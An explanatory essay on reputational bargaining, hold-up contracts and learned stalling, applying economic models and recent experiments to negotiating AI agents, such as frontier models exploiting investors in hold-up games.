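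Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain why a side that has shown itself to be flexible soon gives in when offers are frequent. It keeps delaying only if it thinks the other side is about to soften. Each time the other side holds firm, the flexible side becomes more confident that its opponent is committed, until it gives in. More frequent offers shorten this process. The reasoning resembles that behind the Coase conjecture.

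When both sides may be committed, exchanging offers faster doesn't eliminate the delay. Abreu and Gul prove that as the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches that of the simple concession game, regardless of who proposes when. The concession rate depends on how fast payoffs lose value in real time, so two AI agents exchanging offers every ten seconds could still hold out for weeks if their principals' payoffs lose value over weeks.

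This depends on commitment types being completely inflexible. Abreu and Gul mention a type that demands a certain share but would accept anything above 80 percent of it. That type would accept an offer slightly below its full demand, while a rational bargainer might refuse the same offer in the hope of getting more. The bargaining procedure could then matter again. Instructing an AI agent to open at $90 but accept $84 would create this kind of flexible bargainer.

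### Why the weaker side sometimes concedes at the start

Now suppose the foundry is committed with probability 10 percent and the pump maker with probability 5 percent, with everything else unchanged. At a concession rate of 0.2 a week, the foundry's reputation would reach certainty after 11.5 weeks and the pump maker's after 15.

These dates can't differ in equilibrium. Once the pump maker knew that the foundry was committed, it would have no reason to wait and would concede immediately. A rational foundry planning to concede just before then would hold out a little longer to get that concession. But then the foundry would no longer be conceding at the rate that keeps the pump maker waiting.

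The pump maker therefore has to catch up at the start by conceding immediately with probability 1 − 0.05/0.10, or one half. If it doesn't concede, the chance that it is committed rises from 5 to 10 percent, because half of all pump makers have conceded, all of them rational. From then on, the two reputations grow together. The foundry's expected share rises to 0.5, since half the time it gets 0.6 at once and otherwise it expects 0.4. The pump maker still expects 0.4.

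Fanning and Wolitzky compare this to a race in which the side whose reputation grows more slowly needs a head start. Patience and a higher initial probability of commitment both help a side win. Suppose each side is committed with probability 5 percent, but the pump maker's discount rate is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The foundry then has to concede at twice the rate to keep the pump maker willing to wait, so the foundry's reputation grows twice as fast if it holds out. As a result, the pump maker concedes at the start with probability 78 percent.

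Asking for less can also help. Suppose both sides are again equally patient and each has a 5 percent chance of being committed, but the foundry demands 55 percent instead of 60. Its offer is now more generous, so the pump maker loses more by waiting, and the foundry must concede faster to keep the pump maker waiting. This again makes the foundry's reputation grow faster when it doesn't concede. The pump maker concedes at the start with probability 28 percent. The foundry's expected share rises from 40 to 44 percent, and the pump maker's rises to 45 percent. A principal that tells its agent to demand as much as possible may therefore get less than one that chooses a moderate demand and sticks to it.

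### How much stubbornness does it take?

As commitment types become rarer, the race lasts longer and any advantage in speed matters more. With a commitment probability of 1 in 10,000, the impatient pump maker in the example above would concede at the start 99 percent of the time. Abreu and Gul find that bargainers who can choose among many demands pick nearly compatible ones, so delay almost disappears and the shares approach those in Rubinstein's model. With discount rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the more patient side gets about two thirds.

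One exception is the perfectly symmetric case in which only one demand is available. If both sides demand 60 percent, a fifth of the surplus is lost no matter how rare commitment types become. Abreu and Gul regard this as a special case because a slight difference in patience or demands would remove it. Two firms using the same AI model with the same settings might come close to this symmetry, although they would still lose different amounts by waiting.

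The outcome also depends on where the stubbornness comes from. In a variant by Kambe, which Fanning and Wolitzky summarize, every bargainer starts out rational and then, with some probability, becomes committed to whatever it has just demanded. A bargainer that demands too much may lose the race, so the two sides choose demands that add up to exactly 100 percent and agree immediately, even when commitment is likely. If the foundry has a 10 percent chance of becoming committed, the pump maker has a 5 percent chance and they are equally patient, the foundry gets about 57 percent and the pump maker about 43 percent.

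These predictions assume that each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy, which is a strong assumption for a language model or a person. *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* (Wolitzky, 2012) assumes only that each side knows the other is rational. A bargainer that announces the right demand can then guarantee itself 30 percent of the surplus if it has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming committed to that demand, and 13 percent if the chance is 1 in 1,000.

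Access to an arbitrator does not necessarily help a stubborn bargainer. In *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021), a side with good evidence goes to arbitration as soon as it can, while a side without evidence can bluff. A side that keeps waiting instead of going to arbitration therefore starts to look as though it has no evidence, which can slow the growth of its reputation. If both sides can get to arbitration quickly enough, neither may ever build a convincing reputation, and the dispute can continue indefinitely.

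Stubbornness can also discourage investment. Suppose a foundry can install a cheaper process before it bargains, and the pump maker can't see whether it has done so. Gul found that such hidden investments are nearly efficient when the buyer can revise its offers quickly, but Pei and Vairo show that this can fail when both sides may be stubborn. The pump maker can offer a price between the foundry's old cost and its new one. A foundry with the old process would lose money at that price, so it can hold out without bluffing, and it demands the entire surplus. A foundry with the new process demands less and settles sooner. Such low offers would take away part of the foundry's savings, so foundries sometimes don't invest even though the process would more than pay for itself. This happens only when the savings are large, because otherwise the low offer isn't worth making for the pump maker.

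### One reputation, several opponents

In all these models, a reputation for stubbornness improves a bargainer's terms. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a bargainer with two opponents who can each see how it treats the other. The bargainer is either committed in both negotiations or rational in both. In this model, linking the negotiations never leaves the bargainer better off than keeping them separate, and sometimes leaves it worse off.

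Suppose the pump maker is also negotiating with a motor supplier. If the pump maker concedes to the foundry, the motor supplier learns that the pump maker isn't a commitment type. The motor supplier might still be one, so the pump maker has nothing to gain by holding out against it and concedes to it too. The same happens with the foundry if the pump maker concedes to the motor supplier first.

This changes expected payoffs only if one supplier is more likely at the start to be committed than both the other supplier and the pump maker. Otherwise, even if the two suppliers tie for the strongest reputation, everyone expects the same payoff as in separate negotiations.

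Suppose the motor supplier is committed with probability 20 percent, the pump maker with 10 percent and the foundry with 5 percent. As before, everyone demands 60 percent, the discount rate is 0.1, and the two deals are the same size. In separate negotiations, the pump maker would expect 0.4 from the motor supplier, which has the stronger reputation, and 0.5 from the foundry, which would concede at the start half the time, for a total of 0.9.

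When the negotiations are linked, the motor supplier can wait while the other two contest the foundry's deal. Waiting now delays the pump maker's payoff in both deals, but only the foundry is likely to yield, so the foundry must concede at twice the usual rate to make waiting worthwhile for the pump maker. A foundry that still holds out therefore builds its reputation twice as fast and no longer needs to concede at the start to catch up. Without those early concessions, the pump maker's total payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

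The motor supplier loses as well. In a separate negotiation, the pump maker would have conceded to it immediately half the time. Linking the negotiations removes that chance and lowers the motor supplier's expected share from 0.5 to about 0.44. The foundry still expects 0.4, but it gains if the motor deal is larger. When that deal is twice the size of the foundry's, the pump maker has a 21 percent chance of conceding to both suppliers at the start, and the foundry's share rises to about 0.44. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest, without testing it, that small creditors can win generous terms from an indebted government for a similar reason, because the government has a larger dispute elsewhere.

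The pump maker loses only when its chance of being committed lies between those of the two suppliers. If its chance were the lowest of the three, its total would be unchanged, but the motor supplier would lose and the foundry would gain. Even small chances of commitment can cause the pump maker's loss, which would still be 0.1 if all three probabilities in the example were divided by a hundred.

The pump maker, as the middle player, can be at a greater disadvantage if the suppliers see less. Suppose each supplier learns that the other has signed but not who gave in. A deal then makes the pump maker look less stubborn, since a committed pump maker would have been less likely to sign, so it can lose even if it started with the strongest reputation. It can also lose when it negotiates with one supplier after the other and all three players are equally likely to be committed.

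### When one AI agent bargains with everyone

The models contain no AI, so applying these results to AI agents is an inference. The closest match is a company that uses one agent, with the same limits, to negotiate with many suppliers, somewhat as Walmart does with its chatbot. If one supplier reports that the agent gave way after three refusals, the others have reason to refuse three times. Even without such reports, suppliers who know the agent closes most of its deals may guess that it is flexible.

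A loss like the pump maker's can happen only if suppliers believe the agent follows the same policy with all of them and they learn about its other negotiations. In the basic version, at least one supplier must also have a stronger reputation for stubbornness than the agent. The company can weaken the link between negotiations by setting separate limits for each supplier and keeping the terms confidential. A concession to the foundry then reveals little about what the agent will accept from the motor supplier.

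The company could also make the agent truly inflexible by setting a limit that the software can't exceed. Suppliers who believed the limit was real would have no reason to wait for a concession. But if a supplier was equally inflexible and demanded more than the limit, the negotiation would end in an impasse.

Many companies may rent the same AI model from one developer. A supplier that has bargained against the model when it represented twenty different buyers will know something about how it behaves for the twenty-first. The payoffs in Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's bargaining model don't apply here, because each buyer loses only from its own concessions, but the supplier still learns from each negotiation. If the AI model is publicly available, the supplier could also rehearse against a copy thousands of times to find out when it tends to give in. The copy would not have the buyer's private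 instructions, so the rehearsals would be less useful if those instructions set a firm limit and the agent kept to it.

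## Do AI agents hold up partners who have already invested?

A war of attrition wastes value while the two sides wait, but hold-up usually wastes it earlier, because a firm that foresees hold-up won't invest. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put AI agents at risk of hold-up in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. In one scenario, an aquarium wants to buy a seawater treatment unit. The standard unit is worth $10,000 to the aquarium. The supplier can adapt it for $8,000 to fit the filter collars in the aquarium's tank walls, which raises its value to $22,000. Nobody else would pay anything for the unit, adapted or not.

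Adapting costs the supplier $8,000 and adds $12,000 of value, so the two firms together gain $4,000. But the supplier has to spend the money before it knows what price it will get.

### How an investment weakens the investor

Once the supplier has adapted the unit, it is in the same position as the foundry after buying its mould, and any price above zero is better than no sale. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) called what a partner can take in this situation an appropriable quasi rent, which is roughly how much more an asset is worth in one relationship than anywhere else. The adapted unit is worth nothing elsewhere, so the buyer can take up to its entire value.

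The best-known case of hold-up, whose facts economists still dispute, involves the car-body maker Fisher Body. Klein's *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009) retells it. In 1919 Fisher greatly expanded its capacity to supply General Motors, which could then have demanded lower prices by threatening to buy elsewhere. To prevent this, GM had promised to buy all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at a price that covered Fisher's costs plus a normal return on its capital. In 1922 GM wanted new body plants next to its own assembly plants, but the contract did not provide for them. Fisher resisted until GM agreed to pay for half of the new investment. The price formula stayed the same, so Fisher earned more on less capital of its own. The promise that protected Fisher also kept GM from switching suppliers, and Fisher took advantage of this.

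Almost nothing was wasted in 1922, because Fisher did build the plants where GM wanted them. More was wasted in 1925 and 1926, when the two firms deadlocked over a plant in Flint and Fisher kept supplying Buick bodies from Detroit, which was less efficient. GM ended the dispute by buying the rest of Fisher.

A buyer and a supplier who could each have chosen among many partners come to depend on each other, a change the economist Oliver Williamson called the fundamental transformation. *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?* reports a laboratory test in which people shied away from such deals, though mostly because they disliked risk of any kind. About a quarter of participants showed the extra reluctance that Williamson's idea implies.

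Williamson attributed hold-up to opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile." Klein objects that hold-up doesn't require deceit, only that circumstances change in a way the contract doesn't cover and that the stronger side has too little reputation at stake to hold back. If Klein is right, an AI agent that never lies can still hold up a partner. The aquarium's agent only has to make a low offer and wait for the supplier to accept it.

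### One investment under four contracts

The aquarium can see whether the supplier has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it, so a contract can't make payment depend on the adaptation. It can set a price for the unit, here $15,000. Backward induction then gives the payoffs below, in thousands of dollars with the supplier's first, assuming that a supplier with no alternative accepts a price of zero.

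| Contract | If the supplier adapts | If it doesn't | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8, 22 | 0, 10 | No adaptation |
| Fixed price | 7, 7 | 15, −5 | Aquarium refuses to sign |
| Firm option | 7, 7 | 0, 0 | Adaptation |
| Renegotiable option | −8, 22 | 0, 10 | No adaptation |

With no contract, the aquarium makes a final offer after seeing the unit. It offers nothing or a token $1,000 in either case. The supplier therefore keeps its $8,000, and the deal creates $10,000 of value instead of $14,000.

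A fixed price does even worse. The supplier would get $15,000 for either version, so it would deliver the plain one. The aquarium would then pay $15,000 for something worth $10,000 to it, so it would refuse to sign.

An option lets the aquarium decide whether to buy at $15,000 after it has seen the unit. It gains $7,000 by buying an adapted unit and would lose $5,000 by buying a plain one. If a refusal is final, the supplier can make a sale only by adapting the unit, which earns it $7,000. Any option price above $10,000 and below $22,000 works. In general, the price must exceed both the cost of adapting and the value of the plain unit, but be lower than the value of the adapted one.

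The option stops working if the aquarium can let it lapse and then make a new offer. Once the supplier has adapted the unit, the aquarium can exercise the option, which gains it $7,000, or let it lapse and offer $1,000, which gains it $21,000. The supplier would accept the $1,000, since refusing would leave it worse off. The supplier foresees this, so it doesn't adapt the unit.

A more even balance of power would not necessarily help. Suppose there is no contract and the two sides split the value of the unit evenly. The supplier gets $5,000 for a plain unit and $11,000 for an adapted one, but only $3,000 of that is left after the cost of adapting, so it still prefers not to adapt. It would adapt only if it kept more than two thirds of the value.

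### Why it matters who benefits from the investment

Now suppose the unit is always worth $22,000 to the aquarium, and the supplier can spend $8,000 on a tool that cuts its production cost from $12,000 to zero. The investment costs the same and creates the same value as before, but the benefit now goes to the supplier. Under a fixed price of $15,000, the supplier earns $3,000 without the tool and $7,000 with it, so it buys the tool. The aquarium can ask for a lower price afterward, but the supplier can refuse and insist on the contract price.

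Economists call this a selfish investment, and simple contracts protect it well. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) found that fixed-price contracts backed by ordinary legal remedies for breach can make such investments efficient. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, reached a similar result with a contract that lets the seller choose whether to deliver and bases its payment on that choice. The contract doesn't need to ban renegotiation. But if the supplier in the adaptation problem had the right to deliver at $15,000, it would deliver the plain unit.

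Adapting the unit is a cooperative investment, because it raises the value to the partner. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, found that for such investments, if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, no contract does better than signing nothing and bargaining later. To see why, suppose the figures describe a batch of units, and a contract guarantees the sale of half the batch at a set price. The two sides bargain over the other half and split its value evenly. Adapting the batch raises the value of that half by $6,000, of which the supplier gets $3,000. Without a contract, the supplier would get half of the full $12,000, or $6,000. Neither amount covers the $8,000 cost, but the contract increases the shortfall from $2,000 to $5,000.

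Whether contracts can produce efficient cooperative investment depends on how the parties renegotiate. Schmitz (2001) notes in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* that they can if only one side invests and the parties use a bargaining procedure devised by Hart and Moore, which gives one party the whole gain from renegotiating.

Secrecy can protect an investment that cuts the supplier's own costs, but it removes the reason to make a cooperative investment, one that improves the product for the buyer. Pei and Vairo point out that the supplier gains nothing from such an improvement if the buyer can't see it.

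### What the agents did

In October 2026 Yao and colleagues tested two models, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI. Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to another copy of Sol. The 96 scenarios had buyers ranging from zoos to toll roads, and half of them tripled all the amounts. Each pairing played every scenario under the four contracts and under a fifth condition with no contract, where the prompt included $15,000 as a commonly quoted but non-binding price, for a total of 1,440 games. Each agent received the full rules and payoffs and an instruction to maximize its principal's profit. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and each saw only the other's moves.

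Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the firm option, but in none of the 864 games with a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract. In those 864 games the buyer still bought the plain unit, nearly always for $1,000 or less, and the highest offer was $5,000. Under the fixed price, every seller signed but every buyer refused.

The agents gave reasons that followed the theory. In one game with the renegotiable option, an Opus seller predicted that the buyer would decline the option and offer about zero whether or not the seller adapted. It concluded that adapting would cost 8 and bring in no extra revenue. The buyer did decline the option, and paid $1,000 for the plain unit.

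People facing the same incentives behave differently. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. Yao and colleagues took their four contracts and original numbers from that experiment. The table shows how often both sides took part and the seller invested.

| Contract | Human pairs | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
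| Fixed price | 23.4% | 0% |
| Firm option | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents did slightly better than people under the firm option and much worse in every other condition. With the renegotiable option, 43 of 64 human sellers invested, although their buyers were free to let the option lapse. Many people also invested without a contract, perhaps because they expected a fair price.

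Fairness alone doesn't easily explain why the renegotiable option raised investment above the level without a contract. A buyer who cares about the seller's payoff can name a fair price in both cases, so standard models of such preferences predict the same investment. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest instead that a contract may serve as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. On this account, a buyer who has signed a contract that mentions $15 would find an offer of $1 unfair, and would expect the seller to feel the same.

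The nonbinding price of $15,000 did not influence the AI agents in this way. Hoppe and Schmitz did not test a nonbinding price, so there is no human result to compare this with. A nonbinding price also differs from a signed contract, though the agents ignored signed contracts too when they could.

### Would the buyers have exploited an investment?

Sellers adapted their units only when they had a firm option, so the games don't show how a buyer treats a seller that has adapted without one. To test this, Yao and colleagues told new copies of the buying agents that the seller had or hadn't adapted the unit, with no contract or with a renegotiable option, and recorded the response in 768 cases. Every buyer offered $1,000 or less, even for an adapted unit worth $22,000, or $66,000 in the scenarios with tripled amounts. No buyer exercised the renegotiable option.

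This is the most direct evidence that these agents would hold up an investor. The sellers were right not to trust the buyers, because a seller that adapted and then accepted what the buyers offered would have lost nearly all of the $8,000.

To test whether the instruction to maximize profit caused this behavior, Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games, half with the instruction and half without it. They also stopped asking sellers to state their expected revenue, since that question might have prompted them to do the calculation. Sellers still adapted in every game with the firm option and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract. Buyers questioned separately were no more generous than before. However, even without the instruction, the prompt called each model a sales agent or a procurement agent, and one of its two wordings described the payoffs as profit. An agent told to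 look after a long-term supplier might behave differently.

The models might also have been repeating the textbook answer that an option protects the investor, without working out the payoffs. To check this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers in 384 further games. In one scenario, adapting cost $8,000 and raised the unit's value from $14,000 to $42,000, but the option price was only $10,000. At that price the buyer would exercise the option even for a plain unit, so even a firm option gave the seller's investment no protection, and the seller would gain nothing by adapting. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted. They calculated correctly for their principals, but in this scenario the two firms together missed a net gain of $20,000.

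In other scenarios, the price was above the value of the plain unit but below the cost of adapting, so a seller who adapted would sell at a loss. Only nine of these games reached the decision to adapt. Opus was the seller in all nine and never adapted. Sol declined to sign such contracts, so there is no evidence of what it would have done after signing. In the fixed-price games, buyers signed every contract that cost less than the plain unit was worth to them and rejected every one that cost more.

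The last test gave the investment to the buyer and replaced the seller with a pricing program. A film studio, for instance, could prepare its soundstage for a motion-capture service at four levels:

| Level | Value of the service | Cost of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $145,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | $167,500 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $172,500 | $45,000 |

If the program set the price, it would take all but $500 of the value, so the studio should invest nothing. If the studio's agent set the price, the program would accept $500, and level 2 would be the studio's most profitable investment. Opus and Sol made the most profitable choice in all 768 of their decisions, investing only when they could set the price.

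Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also reluctant to invest when the program set the price. When the models set the price, the best choices would have earned $137,000 on average, but Haiku fell short by $31,800 and Luna by $88,900. Luna's main mistake was offering far more than the minimum the program would have accepted. Telling the models exactly how the program would respond reduced the shortfall to $5,100 for Haiku and $37,200 for Luna.

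### How much weight the experiment can bear

The results are so uniform that chance is not a serious concern. The main uncertainty is how closely the games resemble a real negotiation. The 96 scenarios varied the setting, the wording and the size of the amounts, but the main games all had the same structure. Only two models played them, and Opus never faced another copy of itself. More games of this kind would provide little evidence about how a third model would behave.

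The agents also knew every cost and value in advance. A real supplier may not know what the adaptation is worth to the buyer, so it can't be sure that an option price falls in the range that works. The buyer may not know what the supplier spent. The errors in Liang and Xu's negotiations suggest that models may follow the theory less exactly when they have to estimate these figures.

The parties in each game met only once and could not talk, and both conditions favor hold-up. Yao and colleagues cite laboratory work by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which promises and threats made hold-up less severe among people. Agents might keep promises too, especially if they are trained to be honest, but they could not make any in these games.

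The comparison with people has similar limits, because Hoppe and Schmitz's participants played in a laboratory with different instructions and interface. The 67-percentage-point gap under the renegotiable option is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it doesn't mean that a purchasing manager would protect a supplier two thirds of the time.

### Can the parties rule out renegotiation?

The firm option worked every time in these experiments. Yao and colleagues recommend it to firms whose agents invest in a relationship with another firm's agent, if the parties can commit not to renegotiate. That commitment is hard to make. If the aquarium let its option lapse on an adapted unit, the unit would be worth $22,000 to the aquarium and nothing to the supplier, so both would want a new deal. Schmitz reports that some theorists find it unrealistic to expect the parties to walk away. A trading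 platform could refuse to process a second offer from either agent, but the two principals could still make a deal by phone.

A less demanding solution may be to keep the renegotiable option open while the parties renegotiate. In Yao and colleagues' games, the buyer had to give up the option for good before it could make its own offer. *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities* (Watson and Wignall, 2010) studies options that remain open. Suppose the aquarium offers $1,000 for an adapted unit but can still buy it for $15,000. The supplier can safely refuse, because the aquarium would then rather pay $15,000 and gain $7,000 than go without the unit. For adapting to be worthwhile, the supplier would also have to expect less than $7,000 for a plain unit, since the two sides could still agree on a lower price for one.

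Other economists have argued that a buyer could treat an open option as if it had expired and keep bargaining. Watson and Wignall find that if the option's terms never change, this can be an equilibrium, but so can an outcome that rewards the investment. A contract whose terms vary over time can leave only the equilibrium that rewards the investment. Their result requires the buyer to take the step that completes the trade, such as installing the unit. If the seller completes the trade by delivering, efficient investment is not always possible.

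Evans (2008), in *Simple efficient contracts in complex environments*, also finds that an option with no expiry date generally allows an efficient equilibrium, in a model where one party sets the terms and the other can accept them at any time. Lyon and Rasmusen (2004), in *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*, defend buyers' options by arguing that earlier models mishandled the buyer's threats to act inefficiently. The wording of the option could therefore matter a great deal for agents like Opus and Sol. The experiment shows that an option fails when the buyer can give it up and bargain afresh, but doesn't test one that stays open during bargaining.

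### Giving the investor more power

If the supplier could name a final price, it would charge $22,000 for an adapted unit. It would earn $14,000 after costs, compared with $10,000 for a plain unit, so it would adapt. The aquarium would gain nothing from the sale, but the supplier could pay it a fixed fee in advance without changing its own incentive to invest.

Opus and Sol responded to this power as theory predicts, but Schmitz points out that a final offer is a threat to abandon a profitable deal. If the parties can't commit to walking away under a firm option, it isn't clear why they could do so here. The results for Haiku and Luna add a practical problem, since a principal gains little from the right to set the price if its agent uses it badly. When both sides have to invest, giving one of them all the bargaining power also discourages the other from investing.

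Owning assets can strengthen an investor's bargaining position even when no price is fixed in advance. Grossman and Hart, and later Hart and Moore, asked who should own the assets that a relationship depends on, given that the owner can use them elsewhere if bargaining fails. Suppose the supplier needs a certain machine to sell its units to other customers, who would pay $6,000 for a plain unit and $12,000 for an adapted one. In Grossman and Hart's model, each side gets what it could earn without the other, plus half of the extra gain from dealing with each other. A supplier that owns the machine then gets $8,000 for a plain unit and $17,000 for an adapted one, or $9,000 after costs, so it adapts the unit. If the aquarium owns the machine, the supplier again gets $5,000 for a plain unit and only $3,000 after costs for an adapted one, so it doesn't adapt the unit.

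When only one side invests, it is therefore better in this model to make that side the owner. But this result depends on how the parties bargain. De Meza and Lockwood, whose work Schmitz summarizes, assume that an outside offer matters only if it beats an even split. The supplier with the machine would then get $6,000 for a plain unit and $12,000 for an adapted one, which leaves $4,000 after costs, so it would not adapt the unit even though it owns the machine. In the original problem, ownership has no effect under either assumption because no one else wants the unit.

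A buyer's outside option can give the supplier a reason to invest. Suppose the two sides would normally split the value evenly, but the aquarium could gain $12,000 by buying a rival's system, so it won't accept less from this supplier. The aquarium won't buy a plain unit, which is worth only $10,000, but an adapted one leaves $10,000 for the supplier, or $2,000 after costs. The supplier adapts because it keeps all the value above $12,000. The effect is weaker in practice. In an experiment by Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek, which Yao and colleagues cite, people invested too little even when the buyer's outside option was good enough to determine the price. If the buyer can make a final offer, as in Yao and colleagues' own games, the outside option wouldn't help, since the buyer would take the entire value anyway.

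A merger removes the bargaining between two owners, and GM used one to settle its dispute with Fisher. But Klein notes that managers who no longer keep the profits have less reason to pursue them. He thinks this is why the two firms tried a contract first.

### When the parties will meet again

Ronald Coase doubted that hold-up was important enough to explain mergers, because a firm that exploits one partner usually loses future business. Suppose the aquarium buys a unit regularly and has promised to pay $10,000 for each adapted one. If it keeps its word, it gains $12,000 each time. If it pays nothing once, it gains $22,000 on that deal, but the supplier never adapts a unit again, and the aquarium gains only $10,000 from each later plain unit, which it gets for free. Cheating brings an extra $10,000 today and costs $2,000 in every later deal. Keeping the promise pays if the discount factor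 from one deal to the next is at least 0.83.

The promised price can't be too high. At $15,000 the aquarium would gain only $7,000 per deal, less than it gets from free plain units, so it would cheat no matter how patient it was. The supplier could support that price only by threatening to stop selling to the aquarium entirely, in which case the aquarium would keep paying if its discount factor were at least 0.68.

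Written contracts can still be useful in a continuing relationship. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem* examines cooperative investments for which a fixed-price contract is worthless in a single trade. When the parties trade repeatedly, adding such a contract to their informal understanding sometimes supports more investment. In other cases they do better with the informal understanding alone, depending on how the investment affects the renegotiated price. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, show that even in a single deal, sufficiently patient parties need not underinvest if they can keep investing until they agree on terms.

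An AI agent can take future business into account only if it knows about it. Yao and colleagues told the agents in their prompts that the parties would never meet again, which was true in the game. A company could create the same conditions with a supplier it has used for years if it starts a new copy of its agent for every purchase, gives it no record of past deals, and tells it to maximize profit on the current one. The agent would then have no reason to honor an informal price, and a supplier that understood this would stop adapting its products.

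## When do agents learn to stall?

The agents that declined to adapt the aquarium's treatment unit worked out their moves from the rules and payoffs in a prompt. An agent can also learn how to bargain through training. In reinforcement learning, it negotiates many times, receives a numerical reward after each negotiation, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to higher rewards. If waiting tends to raise its reward, the agent will learn to stall without being told to.

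### When another round pays

Suppose the agent has an offer worth x. If it waits a round, the other side improves the offer by g with probability q and abandons the talks with probability b. Otherwise the offer stands. The agent can therefore expect (1 − b)x + qg in the next round, and its discount factor δ converts that into today's value. Waiting pays when

δ[(1 − b)x + qg] > x.

Take an offer worth 50 and a 40 percent chance of an improvement of 5:

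| Discount factor | Chance that talks collapse | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.0 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 0 | 49.4 | Accept |
| 1 | 5% | 49.5 | Accept |

Slight discounting or a small risk of collapse is enough to make accepting the better choice. With no risk of collapse, the agent should accept once δ falls below about 0.96. With no discounting, it should accept once the risk of collapse exceeds 4 percent. An agent with a poor offer has less to lose, so if the offer were worth only 10, the agent could tolerate a risk of up to 20 percent.

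The condition covers only the next round, but waiting longer can be worthwhile even when waiting one round isn't. If the other side will concede nothing for two rounds and then 20 in the third, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 should wait all three rounds, since 70 three rounds from now is worth 60 today.

An agent can be trained without being given any of these numbers. The people who design the reward decide whether a late deal earns less than an early one, and their choice of opponent determines how often waiting leads to a concession or a collapse in talks.

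### Early agents that learned to wait

In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained small neural networks that exchanged numerical offers without language. Talks had a deadline of 20 rounds, and failure to agree normally earned a reward of −1. Some opponents conceded on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent did.

Suppose the opponent concedes steadily, offering the agent 1/20 of the value in round 1, 2/20 in round 2 and so on. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the agent gains by waiting from round t to the next as long as 0.9(t + 1) is greater than t, which is true until round 9. Chang derives a general formula for the best time to stop, −1/(c ln δ), where a higher c means that the opponent concedes earlier. The formula gives 9.5 rounds for the steady opponent, whose c is 1, and 4.7 for an opponent whose c is 2. If delay doesn't reduce a deal's value, the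 agent should hold out until the last possible moment.

The networks learned much of this by trial and error. Without discounting, the network that decided when to accept waited longer and longer until it overran the deadline and received the penalty, and it eventually tended to accept slightly too early. The network that made offers learned to propose terms its opponent would refuse, which kept the talks going while the opponent's demands fell. Its negotiations lasted 15.1 rounds on average against the steady opponent and 16.9 against one that conceded mostly near the end. This was pure stalling, since the agent could gain only better terms from the extra rounds.

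Chang also let two networks learn by playing each other. In a simple version, the proposer could offer either half of the pie or a tenth of it. When the pie shrank by 10 percent each round, the networks learned to settle close to the first round. When it grew by 30 percent each round, they learned to play for close to 20 rounds, by which time the pie was about 146 times its original size. Waiting in the second case wasn't stalling, because it made the pie larger and both sides could benefit.

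In a version with three issues to settle and a discount factor of 0.95, the accepting network at first accepted whatever it was offered. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began to let some negotiations fail, which left both sides worse off, and the proposing network then made fairer offers. Chang calls this a non-credible threat, the kind Rubinstein's model excludes. Such threats may survive in training because a refusal that sacrifices the gains from one game changes what the opponent offers in later ones, as a reputation would.

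*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes other early agents, neural networks that Green and Plunkett trained on records of haggling on eBay. The agents outperformed people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer.

### A language model rewarded for a low price

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba, to buy products listed on Amazon. It bargained with a copy of the same model that had not received this training, and the software prevented this seller from going below cost. Each side knew only its own price limit. They had six rounds, and in each one the buyer sent a message and the seller replied.

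If the buyer has a budget B, the seller a cost C, and they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P)/|B − C|.

When a deal is possible, the buyer's reward is its share of the surplus. In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. A price of $56 earns the buyer 0, while a price of $30 earns it 0.79. Talks that end without a deal earn 0, and an offer above the budget or a badly formatted message earns −1.

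The formula doesn't include time. A price of $30 earns 0.79 whether it is agreed in the first round or the sixth, so the discount factor within the limit is effectively 1. When the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, no deal is possible, but the buyer has no reason to leave early because quitting at once and talking for all six rounds both earn zero. These negotiations still ran longer than the others at the end of training.

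Liu and colleagues divide the 60 training iterations, each with 512 negotiations, into four phases:

| Iterations | What the buyer did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Lowered its opening offer, which had been close to its budget | Reward rose |
| 12–20 | Opened lowest of all and held out | Talks reached their longest, deals their fewest, and reward stopped rising |
| 20–30 | Opened slightly higher | Deals and reward recovered |
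| 30–60 | Opened lower again, with more persuasive messages | About 90 percent of talks ended in a deal |

On products it had not seen in training, the trained buyer captured 84 percent of the surplus in the deals it made, up from 24 percent before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 captured 44 percent when set to reason at length. Both closed about 92 percent of deals.

### Was the deadlock stalling?

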